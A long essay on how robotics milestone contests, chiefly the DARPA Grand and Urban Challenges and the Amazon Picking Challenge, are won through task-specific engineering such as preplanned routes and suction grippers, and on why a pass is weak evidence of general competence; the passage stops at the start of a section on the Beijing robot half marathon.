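# How public milestone challenges for general competence get passed without the competence

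## What a milestone challenge is supposed to prove

A milestone challenge is a publicly announced task, with rules for passing, that its organizers present or the public widely interprets as a sign of a broader ability. Robotics has had many, such as driving a vehicle across a desert with nobody aboard, running a race on two legs, and tidying a kitchen. The task usually matters less than the ability it is meant to show. Armies and haulage firms would like vehicles that can drive themselves, but few people need one that can only cross a particular stretch of the Mojave.

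The DARPA Grand Challenge is probably the best-known modern example. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over 142 miles of desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, within a ten-hour limit. Fifteen vehicles qualified, and the best of them travelled 7.4 miles. Ten years later, DARPA (2014) distinguished the immediate goal of finishing the course from the longer-term aim of speeding up the development of vehicles that could replace soldiers on dangerous missions such as supply convoys. A vehicle can finish the course long before robot convoys are practical. In several later contests, teams passed by engineering for the particular task, within the rules, and the public credited them with the broader ability.

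### Money, publicity, coordination and measurement

Sponsors set challenges for several reasons at once. A prize draws in labor and equipment that the sponsor does not pay for. DARPA barred entrants from using federal funds and owed nothing unless somebody finished. Challenges also bring publicity. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) counted more than 450 US television news segments within three days of the race. A third purpose is to coordinate people who would otherwise work apart. More than 400 people attended the first competitors' conference, and 86 teams submitted technical papers, which DARPA published so that rivals could read each other's designs. The last purpose is measurement. In a report to Congress after a second race, DARPA (2006) wrote that the format allowed direct comparison of many competing technologies. The same report also gave as a goal a demonstration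 that could "shift perceptions" among engineers and military users, which is closer to publicity.

These purposes can conflict. DARPA declared its 2004 goals achieved although no vehicle finished, which was fair given that its goals were to recruit more people, find new talent and accelerate the technology. But much of its evidence for the recruiting goals consisted of news coverage, website hits and emails from interested strangers. The event was much less useful as a measurement. Four vehicles failed in or just outside the start area, which showed that they were unready but gave too little information to compare their designs.

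The choice of task was also a compromise. DARPA's planners thought existing research had concentrated on difficult terrain at very low speeds, so they started instead with vehicles driving at 15 to 20 miles per hour on unimproved roads marked out by closely spaced waypoints. This made a race that people could enter and watch, but it removed most of the route-finding that a convoy driver sometimes has to do. A sponsor who wants wide participation also has reason to announce the task early and keep it stable, even though surprising the entrants would be a better way to measure general ability.

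Publicity goes to whatever looks impressive. In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58, then fell after the line and hit a padded barrier. AP's *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) described the games as a showcase for Chinese robotics amid rivalry with the United States. The games also had contests in household tasks, but the sprint made the headline. The day before the record, China's official *People's Daily* had written that housekeeper and caregiver robots were still in a pilot phase.

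### Why people read a pass as general ability

When a person can do one hard thing, it is reasonable to infer that they have related abilities. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. The pattern has held up across test batteries and populations, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Employers rely on this pattern when they hire people based on exam results.

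People carry the habit over to machines. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to human volunteers and to ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot. The chatbot got 82% right against 67% for the humans, but how hard humans found a problem had no bearing on whether the chatbot solved it. Other participants then predicted the chatbot's performance. Seeing it solve a problem that humans find hard raised their estimate of its chances on a different problem more than seeing it solve an easy one did. That inference would have been sensible for a human pupil, but it made their predictions about the chatbot worse.

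An experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that something stronger than habit leads people to expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. Each of 203 participants answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated the scores of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Although the researchers had matched the human and AI partners for accuracy in each topic, participants expected the AI's abilities to go together much more closely than a person's. Feedback on the AI's actual scores did not correct this expectation.

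However, people do not generalize from everything they see. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people judging how a model would do on one question after seeing its answer to another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer did not change what people expected on the second. But people did generalize between questions that seemed related, and as a result, short interactions left them overconfident about the largest models in settings where mistakes had serious consequences.

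All three experiments concern software that answers questions, so applying their findings to robots requires a further inference. But roboticists report the same bias. After a humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record in Beijing in April 2026, Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan told Scientific American that people wrongly assume such a run is harder than folding laundry (*A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human*, 2026).

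The inference is not always wrong for machines either. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Abilities are less strongly correlated in humans. The figure should be read with caution, though, because later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, which inflates the correlations, and because developers optimize for benchmarks they know about. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 64% among models released since September 2024, but that group contains only four models. One success is a fair guide to others when the same underlying improvement produced them all. If a robot's builders spent a year on a single course, its success there does not give the same assurance about other tasks.

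### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a founder of the robot maker iRobot, wrote that people mistake performance for competence. His 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, starts with a visitor to a foreign city who asks a stranger for directions. If the answer is confident and sensible, the visitor reasonably assumes that the stranger can also explain how to pay on the bus. Similarly, someone who can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can presumably also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labeling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but couldn't answer those questions. Brooks wrote that when people hear of such a feat, they "generalize from that performance to a competence" that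 a human performer would have.

Current models that take both images and text easily answer questions like the one in the Frisbee example. The distinction between performance and competence still holds, but it needs sharpening because Brooks used "competence" in two senses. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) argued that chess programs lack human competence because they cannot explain why a move is good and do not know that they are playing a game. No race or obstacle course could settle that claim, because it is about understanding. The 2017 essay adds a claim about behavior, that a small change in the rules would defeat the programs that beat the world's best at chess and Go but would not throw a human player. A contest can test this second claim by changing the rules.

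For milestone challenges, general competence matters only in the behavioral sense, which is the ability to do a whole family of tasks, including ones the builders did not prepare for. It can be observed as transfer, meaning performance on new objects, places or tasks without further preparation by people. Narrow engineering is work that raises the chance of passing one test and adds little to performance on similar tasks. Most real systems lie between general and narrow, and a single project often contains both kinds of work.

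### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before roboticists did. Construct validity is whether a test measures the thing it is named for. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the classic 1955 account by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote that the question arises whenever somebody reads a test as a measure of a quality that nobody can measure directly. Anyone can check whether a vehicle covered 142 miles of desert track, so the question arises only when a reader takes that distance as a measure of how well machines can drive.

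Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break validity into parts, two of which apply readily to contests. A task has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of the ability. A desert trail covers rocks, slopes and bends, but not city traffic. A task has predictive validity if its results forecast later performance. DARPA checked something like this and found that rankings at the qualifying event for its 2005 race closely matched the race results. But the organizers had built the qualifying course to resemble the desert one, so the match is evidence that the contest was consistent, but only weak evidence of how well the vehicles would drive anywhere else.

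AI benchmark developers have been no more careful. Bean and colleagues reviewed articles on 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Where the articles defined the ability being tested, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. A test can also reliably measure the wrong thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported score for social bias, ranked the models more as reasoning tests did than as other bias tests did. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the critical literature, the problem is worst when a benchmark is presented as a measure of general capabilities, as milestone challenges usually are.

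Desai and colleagues could find the mismatch because they had dozens of tests and dozens of models to correlate. A milestone challenge typically has one task, one day and a handful of entrants, so observers must decide how much a single pass should change their opinion.

### The inference in odds

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose that an entrant is either general (it has the broad ability) or narrow (its builders engineered it for this test). Then:

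**posterior odds of general competence = prior odds × P(pass | general) / P(pass | narrow)**

The prior odds are the odds an observer gives, before the contest, that the entrant is general. P(pass | general) is the probability that a general system would pass, and P(pass | narrow) is the probability that a narrow one would. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass favors general competence.

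This example uses prior odds of 1 to 9, a 10% chance, and two invented tests. In the first, teams know the course and can prepare thoroughly. In the second, the course is secret until the start, which makes the test harder for everybody and much harder for narrow systems.

| | Known course | Secret course |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of general systems | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Pass rate of narrow systems | 0.4 | 0.02 |
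| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 30 |
| Odds of general competence after a pass | 2 to 9 | 30 to 9 |
| Probability of general competence after a pass | about 18% | about 77% |

Of the 1,000 entrants, 100 are general systems and 900 are narrow. On the known course, 80 general and 360 narrow systems pass, so most of those that pass are narrow. On the secret course, 60 general systems pass and only 18 narrow ones.

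The secret course fails more of the truly general systems, but passing it is still far better evidence of generality. The difference comes almost entirely from the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the pass rate of narrow systems, which narrow engineering raises. If teams prepared so well for the known course that narrow systems passed as often as general ones, 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a pass would leave the observer's probability that the system is general at 10%, where it began. The AI researcher François Chollet addressed a related fault in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which proposes a way to quantify how much generalization a test demands and so to weed out tests that demand none.

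A failure means about the same on either course: it lowers the probability of general competence from 10% to about 4%.

The public goes wrong in estimating the denominator. Hardly anyone who can drive 142 miles of desert track is unable to drive in town, so for people the denominator is close to zero and a pass is nearly conclusive. Spectators who apply the human figure to a machine will overrate the pass, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound. The right figure for a machine depends on what its builders did. Teams have raised it in at least six ways, covered in turn below: learning the course in advance, building a machine for a single event, putting a human operator behind the robot, exploiting gaps in the rules or the scoring, training on the announced tasks, and showing the one good run out of many.

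### Fair play and real advances

Very little of this is cheating. The rules allow a team to study the course and build for it, and the prize rewards doing so. By 2009, organizers of robot competitions were complaining that contests encourage solutions fitted to particular rules. Engineers outside contests also build for specific tasks, because a factory that needs one part welded doesn't need a robot that can do other jobs.

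A pass can also be a real advance without being the one people took it for. A failure can produce advances too. None of the 2004 entries covered even 6% of the course, but the experts DARPA asked to review them still listed noteworthy technologies. Some would help almost any robot vehicle, such as shock isolation for sensors and a path-planning algorithm that needed little computing power. Others were methods for collecting terabytes of terrain data and for recording a route and playing it back. Those would be valuable to a convoy that drives the same road every week, but of little help on a road that nobody has surveyed.

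## Knowing the course in advance

Driving across unfamiliar terrain means choosing a route, setting a speed for each stretch, keeping to the track and avoiding obstacles. People who describe the course to a machine beforehand do part of this work for it. When DARPA reran its desert race in 2005, the organizers chose the route, and on race morning 21 people on one team planned its robots' speeds and exact line through the bends. The robots still had a lot to do, but less than the phrase "drove itself across the desert" suggests.

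### The 2005 Grand Challenge

The second race took place on October 8, 2005, over 132 miles of the Mojave, starting and finishing at Primm, Nevada. The prize had doubled to $2 million and the time limit was again ten hours. DARPA kept the course secret until two hours before the start, then gave each team a computer file listing 2,935 waypoints, one every 237 feet on average, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the builders' account of the winning robot, reports that the file also gave a speed limit for each part of the course, between 5 and 50 mph, and the width of the corridor the robots had to stay inside. The corridor was 3 to 30 meters wide and generally matched the width of the road. Waypoints were closer together in turns.

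Nobody could help a robot after the start, though officials in a chase vehicle could stop it by radio. Its builders next saw it at the finish line if it got that far. DARPA also made overtaking easier by having officials pause a slower robot when a faster one caught up, so that the faster one could drive around it like any stationary obstacle.

Thrun and colleagues wrote that the robots needed no global path planning, which means choosing a route across the whole map, because the file gave the approximate route. The robots still had to find the road within the corridor and avoid the obstacles on it, which was difficult. All 23 robots that started had the file, but only five finished, four of them within the time limit.

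### Twenty-one people and two robots

The Red Team, from Carnegie Mellon University, added the most to what DARPA supplied. Its leader, William "Red" Whittaker, entered two robots, Sandstorm and H1ghlander.

Planning ahead was useful partly because of stopping distances. A robot moving slowly enough to stop within the range of its sensors doesn't need to know what lies beyond. Urmson (2005), a member of the team, analyzed off-road driving and found that a robot can go faster if it can safely swerve around obstacles instead of stopping, but that this requires some prior knowledge or assumption. Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* that good human drivers slow down for harsh ground because they can read the terrain or already know the course, but that robots could not yet do this without preplanning.

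Starting months before the race, team members drove nearly 3,000 miles of desert tracks, recording the shape of the road with laser scanners. They built a 1.8-terabyte database from these scans, elevation models, and satellite and aerial photographs that showed details three feet across. In desert trials, they found the highest speeds the robots could safely hold on different kinds of ground.

On race morning, 13 route editors, three speed setters, three managers, a statistician and a strategist waited in a mobile office near the start. When DARPA's file arrived, software laid the course over the stored imagery and replaced each corner between waypoints with a smooth curve. It calculated a safe speed for each curve and lowered any speed that exceeded the limits from the trials. It then cut the route into segments, which the managers divided among the editors.

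The editors adjusted the line by hand, switching between photographs, topographic maps and scans. They moved it away from cliff edges and drew tight turns the way a racing driver would take them. They marked stretches near gates, washouts and underpasses as "slow", and paved roads and dry lake beds as "warp speed". The managers kept reassigning segments until at least four people had reviewed every part of the route. The team's leaders studied the projected times. Whittaker ordered finishing times of 6.3 hours for H1ghlander and 7.0 for Sandstorm, and the software adjusted the speeds to fit.

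If all 21 people worked the full two hours, they did 42 hours of planning for two robots that drove for about 14 hours in total. That is three hours of planning for each hour of driving, not counting the months of mapping. Much of what looked like the robots' judgment, such as slowing down before a washout, came from a person who had looked at a photograph of the washout that morning.

Both robots finished in about seven hours, but Stanley, Stanford University's entry, beat them with a time of 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds. H1ghlander had started first, and Stanley passed it at mile 101.5. H1ghlander finished more than half an hour behind the time Whittaker had ordered.

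### Why Sandstorm failed in 2004

The Red Team had used much the same method a year earlier. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) reports that team members first tried to map the whole region accurately. They spent about 1,000 hours correcting road data across some 50,000 square miles before deciding this was impractical. They chose instead to wait for DARPA's file and correct only the narrow strip that the race would use. The file, with 2,586 waypoints, arrived about three hours before the start, and 14 editors went to work on it with roughly 650 gigabytes of map data.

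Sandstorm set the day's best distance of 7.4 miles and hit three fence posts on the way. Its sensors detected the posts, but its software did not steer around them, a weakness the engineers already knew about. The preplanned route contributed to the two more serious incidents that followed.

In the first, Sandstorm hit a large boulder at the side of the track. The planned path lay about a meter left of the middle of the road, and in places the onboard software could make corrections only within a corridor one meter wide. Sandstorm had found the road and was following it until the corridor narrowed and forced it off. Urmson and colleagues concluded that it would have avoided the boulder with looser limits.

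Sandstorm's run ended in a hairpin bend. The planned path consisted of straight pieces, and a sharp angle between two of them made the software discard the laser data. The vehicle then followed GPS alone and cut the corner by 1.5 to 2 meters. The engineers attributed this equally to GPS error, the angular path and the steering software's tendency to cut corners. A wheel dropped off the edge and the vehicle got stuck.

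Planning ahead had simplified the robot's task, as intended. Urmson and colleagues wrote that an onboard planner can be much simpler when it has accurate maps. But a robot that relies on people's knowledge of the road is also affected by their mistakes, and Sandstorm had little ability to correct them.

Six weeks before the second race, a rival group, Team Overbot, wrote in its *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (2005) that manual preplanning had been "not greatly helpful" in the first, since Sandstorm had crashed three times in eight miles despite it. The team thought stored maps added little because DARPA's waypoints already followed the roads so closely. It also reported that Team DAD, which got almost as far as Sandstorm, had privately admitted to only following the line between waypoints as precisely as possible. If this second-hand account is true, a vehicle that made little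 attempt to detect the road nearly matched the best entry of 2004.

The 2005 result counts against Overbot's verdict, though not decisively. Two robots with preplanned routes finished, but *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2006) reports that they had also covered over 3,500 kilometers of desert trails in testing. The team's lessons from 2004 were mostly about the robot itself, such as giving it a proper internal map of its surroundings and leaving more time for tests.

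### Stanley

The winner needed far less human planning. DARPA had told teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically drive the whole course, so the Stanford team, led by Sebastian Thrun, took a Volkswagen Touareg and treated the race as a software problem. Its preparation on race morning was fully automatic and took about 20 seconds on a laptop.

The program first added extra points where the route curved, and then moved the points to make the path smoother. In slightly simplified notation, it chose the positions x that

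**minimize Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|² − β Σ cos θₙ + Σ f(xₙ)**

Here yᵢ is a point on DARPA's original route and xᵢ is its adjusted position, so the first term keeps the path close to the original. The angle θₙ is the change of direction at point n. Its cosine is largest when the path runs straight, so the second term favors gentle bends, and β sets how strongly. The function f is close to zero inside the corridor and rises to infinity at the edge, which keeps the path within bounds. The program then fitted a smooth curve through the points and lowered the speed limit wherever a turn would push the vehicle sideways too hard.

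| Part of the driving | Red Team's robots | Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the route | DARPA | DARPA |
| Shaping the line through bends | Software, then 13 editors | Software |
| Anticipating rough ground | Editors, using photographs and scans | Onboard sensors, after the first bumps |
| Finding the road and avoiding obstacles | Onboard sensors and software | Onboard sensors and software |

Stanley relied more on learning. Its lasers could reliably detect obstacles up to about 22 meters away, which was far enough for 25 mph, but the team expected to need 35 mph, so it used a color camera to extend the range. As Stanley drove, its software learned the colors of a patch of ground that the lasers had found to be flat, then looked for the same colors up to 70 meters ahead. If no clear road showed within 40 meters, Stanley slowed to 25 mph. The camera controlled only speed, because a change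 of color does not always mean an obstacle. On a test course, the system had failed to recognize drivable grass from a distance. Thrun and colleagues estimated that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes and might have lost to Sandstorm.

The team also used machine learning to fix a serious fault in the laser system. Small errors in the estimate of the vehicle's tilt made flat ground look like a wall. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the software adjusted its settings until its classification of drivable ground matched the driver's. This cut the share of drivable ground misclassified as obstacles from 12.6% to 0.002%.

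Following the waypoints would probably not have been enough. In Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest part of the course, DARPA's corridor did not match the road well, and Stanley drove on average 66 centimeters to the right of the corridor's center. Stanley's builders suspected that driving 66 centimeters further left would have been fatal in many places.

Stanley's software started from DARPA's file to find the road. It treated the road as roughly parallel to the line of waypoints and searched for the edges at right angles to that line. It then steered toward the middle, which avoided most obstacles without having to detect them, because rocks, brush and fence posts tend to be at the sides of desert roads. On 68.2% of the course, Stanley drove at a speed calculated before the start from the file's speed limits and the sharpness of the turns. On the rest, it slowed down in response to its sensors.

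Stanley's win shows that a team could win without the Red Team's elaborate planning. Scientific American reported that many teams copied DARPA's file to their robots unchanged. It is harder to say how much the file helped, since every robot had it. Later DARPA programs that hid the course entirely are better evidence of that.

The 2005 race tested whether a vehicle could follow a described desert road for hours without help, keep to the drivable part when the description was a little off, and get around stationary obstacles. Reliability was a large part of this. In December 2004 Stanley could drive about one mile between failures serious enough for a human to take over. By July it could drive 20 miles, and it completed the last 418 miles before the qualifying event with no such failure. The race did not test route choice or driving among moving vehicles. Thrun and colleagues wrote that Stanley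 could not drive in traffic and could not tell tall grass from rocks.

This puts the race between the known course and the secret course of the earlier example. Nobody could rehearse the exact route, but everyone knew it would be desert track with closely spaced waypoints, and Stanford had practiced on the 2004 course. Finishing was therefore good evidence that a robot could drive other desert roads with a similar waypoint file, but weak evidence that it could drive roads without one.

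### The 2007 Urban Challenge

DARPA's next race, held in November 2007 on the streets of a disused air force base in California, added traffic. Vehicles had to cover 60 miles within six hours while obeying traffic law among other robots and human-driven cars. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* (Leonard, How and colleagues, 2008) describes Talos, the Land Rover entered by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and shows how the task became easier between the first announcement and the race.

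DARPA originally said teams would get a road network with only sparse waypoints, so a vehicle would have to work out where the road ran between them. The MIT team designed Talos for this. Where the map and the sensors disagreed about the position of a lane, Talos followed the sensors. But 24 hours before the race, DARPA gave teams a file with the positions of roads, intersections and parking spaces, and the number of lanes. Leonard and colleagues compared it to the digital street map in a car's navigation system. DARPA also provided aerial photographs. On race day each team received a list of checkpoints, and its vehicle had to find its own way between them. This required more route planning than in 2005, but people had already mapped the network.

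Talos showed at the qualifying event that it could manage with the sparse description. When it was clear that the race would not test this, the MIT engineers used the aerial photographs to add about 100 waypoints of their own to improve their chances. Talos still gave priority to its sensors. It finished fourth of the six teams that completed the race, out of 11 that started and 35 that came to the qualifier.

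The harder design had drawbacks. Talos's estimate of the lane's position sometimes jumped as new data came in, leaving the car facing a curb that it would not cross. On a steep gravel road, its software repeatedly misidentified the crest as a curb. The car stood still until the software relaxed its rule against crossing curbs, which it did after 30 seconds without progress. Talos also collided with Cornell University's car after its software misidentified a stationary vehicle as part of the roadside and so estimated the road's position incorrectly.

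Designing for the harder version also had benefits. Talos handled many traffic and intersection situations that the team had never tested, with little or no adjustment. Leonard and colleagues credited the decision to build a general-purpose system instead of tuning one to DARPA's test cases. The race rewarded this transfer to the extent that traffic was unpredictable, but it did not reward the ability to find roads from a sparse map.

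Building for the original rules probably slowed MIT in the race, though one team's result can't settle the matter. The team was new to these contests and had 18 months to prepare. It had not finished software that would have used curbs to locate the lane and might have prevented much of the trouble on the gravel road. It was also unlucky, since its mission included three trips over that road and, as far as the team knew, no other team had to make more than one. If organizers relax a difficult requirement late on, the extra effort of teams that took it seriously goes unrewarded, and next time those teams have reason to wait and see.

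DARPA's short-term aim in 2007 was a vehicle that could pass the California driving test. Leonard and colleagues list the new requirements as keeping to lanes, taking turns at intersections, passing, merging and maneuvering among other traffic. The list omits pedestrians and traffic lights, though a driving examiner would expect a candidate to stop for both. MIT capped its vehicle, Talos, at 25 mph, the highest speed for which it had validated its vehicle model, which was fast enough to finish the course.

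### Commercial driverless cars also use maps

One reply is that this sort of preparation is normal. Driverless taxis use detailed maps that their operators make in advance, and nobody thinks the rides are fake. This reply is good if the operator will supply the same kind of map wherever the vehicle works, because the map is then part of the product and a test should include it.

The important measure is how much data, time and human work it takes to make a system do one further task. A taxi company can map a district and then sell rides there for years, so the cost of mapping per ride becomes small. The Red Team drove about 22 miles of reconnaissance for every mile of the race course and then used 21 people to plan a single crossing. Stanley's 20 seconds of computing would suit a supply convoy on an unfamiliar road much better, but somebody would still have to lay out a waypoint every 237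 feet.

The other reply is that DARPA never promised a finished product. Its director, Anthony Tether, told Scientific American that the aim was to energize engineers to tackle the problems preventing fast, safe driving over unfamiliar terrain. "Our job is to take the technical excuse off the table," he said. The race did well by this standard. Thrun and Whittaker both said investors had made them lucrative offers in the days before the race. Some of the useful inventions came from losing teams. David Hall built a spinning sensor with 64 lasers for Team DAD's 2005 entry, which did not finish. Two years later, Talos carried a 64-laser scanner from Hall's company, Velodyne, and relied on it heavily to detect vehicles and hazards.

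Tether's defense is a reply to critics who say DARPA wasted its money, but it doesn't support the view that Stanley's win was a sign that driverless cars were nearly ready.

In its 2005 paper, the Overbot team compared the Grand Challenge to the first automatic aircraft landing, in 1937. Automatic landing became usable only in the late 1960s and widespread in the 1990s. A convincing demonstration of automated freeway driving in 1997 was not followed up, because the program lost its funding the next year. The team concluded that commercial payoff might be decades away, and spent half as much on the second race as on the first.

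In October 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened paid driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area. That was 15 years after Stanley's win and almost 13 after the Urban Challenge. The delay was somewhat shorter than Overbot had feared, but very long for anyone who thought in 2005 that the main problem was solved.

Missing competence explains only part of the delay. In 2005 a long-range laser scanner cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000, and companies also had to raise money and satisfy regulators. But much of the work in those years went into what the races had left out or barely measured, above all safety around people. Talos took fourth place despite colliding with other vehicles twice in about 55 miles, a collision rate that would quickly put a taxi company out of business.

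## Machines built for one event

The desert teams used maps to reduce what their robots had to work out. The right body or tool can do the same. To pick up a bottle with fingers, a robot has to locate it, detect which way it is lying, choose a place for each finger and control the squeeze. With a strong suction cup, the robot only has to touch a fairly smooth part of the bottle. Similarly, some rescue robots rolled on wheels or tracks instead of walking.

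Spectators may still credit the robot with the perception and dexterity that a person would need.

### The Amazon Picking Challenge

By 2015 robots were carrying shelves to the workers in Amazon's warehouses, but people still did most of the picking. Amazon started a contest to encourage research on automating picking. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016), a review by two organizers and several competitors, describes the first round. Twenty-six teams, nearly all from universities, came to Seattle. Each robot had 20 minutes to move 12 items from 12 shelf bins into a container, with no human control.

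The teams knew the 25 possible products in advance, which included cookies, a rubber duck, a spark plug and two softcover books. Before each run, the team also received a file listing the contents of every bin. A robot earned 10 points for an item that was alone in its bin, 15 if the bin held one other item and 20 if it held more, with small bonuses for awkward products. It lost 12 points for removing the wrong item. The maximum score was 190.

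A team from the Technische Universität Berlin won with 148 points, picking ten correct items and one wrong one. MIT came second with 88 points, and the third team scored 35. About half the teams scored nothing, and the 26 robots together picked only 36 correct items.

### Why suction won

The Berlin robot's hand was the crevice nozzle of an ordinary vacuum cleaner with a suction cup on the end. Eppner, Höfer and colleagues explain in *Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge* that this simplified the rest of the system. The cup worked almost wherever it touched an object, so the cameras did not have to find the object's exact position. The nozzle was thin enough to slip between items or push them aside, so the software did not have to plan a careful path around them. The robot used only two picking motions, one from above and one from the side. In both, it pressed the nozzle into the object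 until the object was up against a wall, the floor of the bin or another item.

The team simplified recognition in a similar way. Its software had the shape of the shelf and a list of the few products in the bin. It only had to find which part of the image showed the target product, rather than identify an object out of everything a warehouse might hold.

Of the 13 teams that scored any points, eight used suction. Correll and colleagues give physical reasons for its success. Fingers have to press on an object from opposite sides, in careful alignment, while a suction cup needs only one area of contact. A vacuum cleaner also keeps pulling air, so it can hold an object even when the seal leaks. Correll and colleagues wrote that vacuum grippers "sidestepped" the problems of planning a grasp and of shifting an object within the hand.

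The choice of products also favored suction, since only two of the 25, a wire-mesh pencil cup and a set of foam balls, were hard to pick up that way. The bins were much emptier than real ones, which may hold dozens of items pressed together, and the reviewers thought this might have steered teams toward suction and simple grippers. A contest with more mesh, cloth and tightly packed shelves would have suited robots with hands better.

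The Berlin team's winning performance was repeatable. Its members reran each of the contest's five shelf arrangements twice and averaged 117.6 points, and only one of the ten runs would have put them second. But the robot kept failing at the same tasks. Eight of the runs included a large box that had to be tilted to come out of its bin, and the robot never managed it. It also failed to pick the small spark plug in nine of ten attempts. Many people would have assumed that the winner had the dexterity to tilt a box in a tight space.

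In 2016 the list grew to 39 products, again all known in advance, and Amazon added a stowing task, in which robots moved items from a container to the shelf. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) describes a gripper that could handle every product on the list. It was 40 centimeters long, to reach the back of the bins, and had a rotating suction cup and a pinching mechanism for items that were hard to pick up by suction. The team trained its recognition software on about 20,000 images of the products and wrote rules to exclude grasps that had failed on particular products. Delft scored 214 of 246 points for stowing but only 105 of 185 for picking, where it tied with another team and won because its first pick was faster.

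Delft's strongest rivals used a different mechanical aid. They put the container under the shelf and moved a board into place as a ramp, so that anything the robot dropped slid in. Hernandez and colleagues reported that this improved scores. They had also considered a ramp for Delft's robot, but the rail that carried its arm left no room for a tidy one.

### New items in 2017

A fixed list of items is a poor model of a company that sells about 400 million products in the United States. In 2017 the organizers made half the items in each run new to the teams. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) reports that teams received the new items 45 minutes before the run; another team's paper reports 30. Engineers could still prepare for these items, but they had less than an hour to collect the data and do the work of adapting their systems.

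An Australian team built Cartman, the winning robot. Two new items at a time went into a container, where a camera photographed each in seven positions. Software traced their outlines and a person corrected any errors. This took about seven minutes for all the items, and the recognition software then trained on the pictures for about half an hour. In the final, which combined stowing and picking, Cartman stowed 14 of 16 items and picked all nine that were available from its order, scoring 272 points.

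The new rule made recognition harder, but teams could still build hardware specifically for the event. In 2016 the same team had used a jointed robot arm, which was difficult to maneuver inside Amazon's shelf, and had come sixth in picking and 14th in stowing. For 2017 it built Cartman, a frame with rails that moved its tools in straight lines. The 2017 rules also let teams design their own storage, so the Australians built two open boxes much like Amazon's red containers. The robot could reach in from above, and the same recognition software worked for both. Scales underneath checked each item's weight against what the camera had identified.

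People also made some of the decisions about how to hold items. Wade-McCue, Kelly-Boxall and colleagues (2017) say in *Design of a Multi-Modal End-Effector and Grasping System* that the team designed its gripper's fingers for the known items that suction could not handle. For the competition, team members manually assigned each item a picking method, including whether to use suction or fingers.

A joint team from MIT and Princeton came closer to a robot that could handle unfamiliar objects. Its robot picked up whatever looked easiest to grasp, held it up to the cameras and compared it with ordinary product photographs, so new items required no further training. *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of several versions of the recognition software. For each picture of an object the robot was holding,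 the software chose among 20 products, ten known and ten new.

| Version of the software | Known objects | New objects | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for known objects | 99.7% | 29.5% | 78.1% |
| Tuned for new objects | 56.8% | 82.1% | 64.6% |
| Both, with a first step to guess whether the object is known | 93.6% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Under the 2015 or 2016 rules, the first version would have been the obvious choice, and its near-perfect score would not have shown that it got most new objects wrong. Even on the mixture, it beat the version that was best with new objects. A team benefits from preparing for unfamiliar items only if the contest includes enough of them and gives them enough weight.

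The MIT-Princeton robot won the separate stowing round and was the only one to stow all 20 items, but it scored 115 points in the combined final and came fifth of eight. Morrison and colleagues found that the teams' scores diverged mainly in the picking phase, when robots had to find particular items, some of them buried. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that grasping an object before identifying it works better for emptying a container than for finding a particular item. Trouble with new objects probably doesn't explain the result, since the robot made no scoring errors in the final and its grasps succeeded slightly more often than Cartman's.

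Suction still worked after the rules changed. Cartman and the MIT-Princeton robot both relied on a suction cup, with fingers for items it could not hold, and this combination handled most of the unfamiliar goods because most packaged products have a smooth patch. The cup therefore counts as narrow engineering if the claim is that robots can handle objects as people do, but not if the claim is that they can pick warehouse stock.

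### The Beijing half marathon

A humanoid robot's body can be designed for one event, even though humanoids are meant to be general-purpose machines. Their makers give them a human shape so that they can use tools and buildings designed for people.

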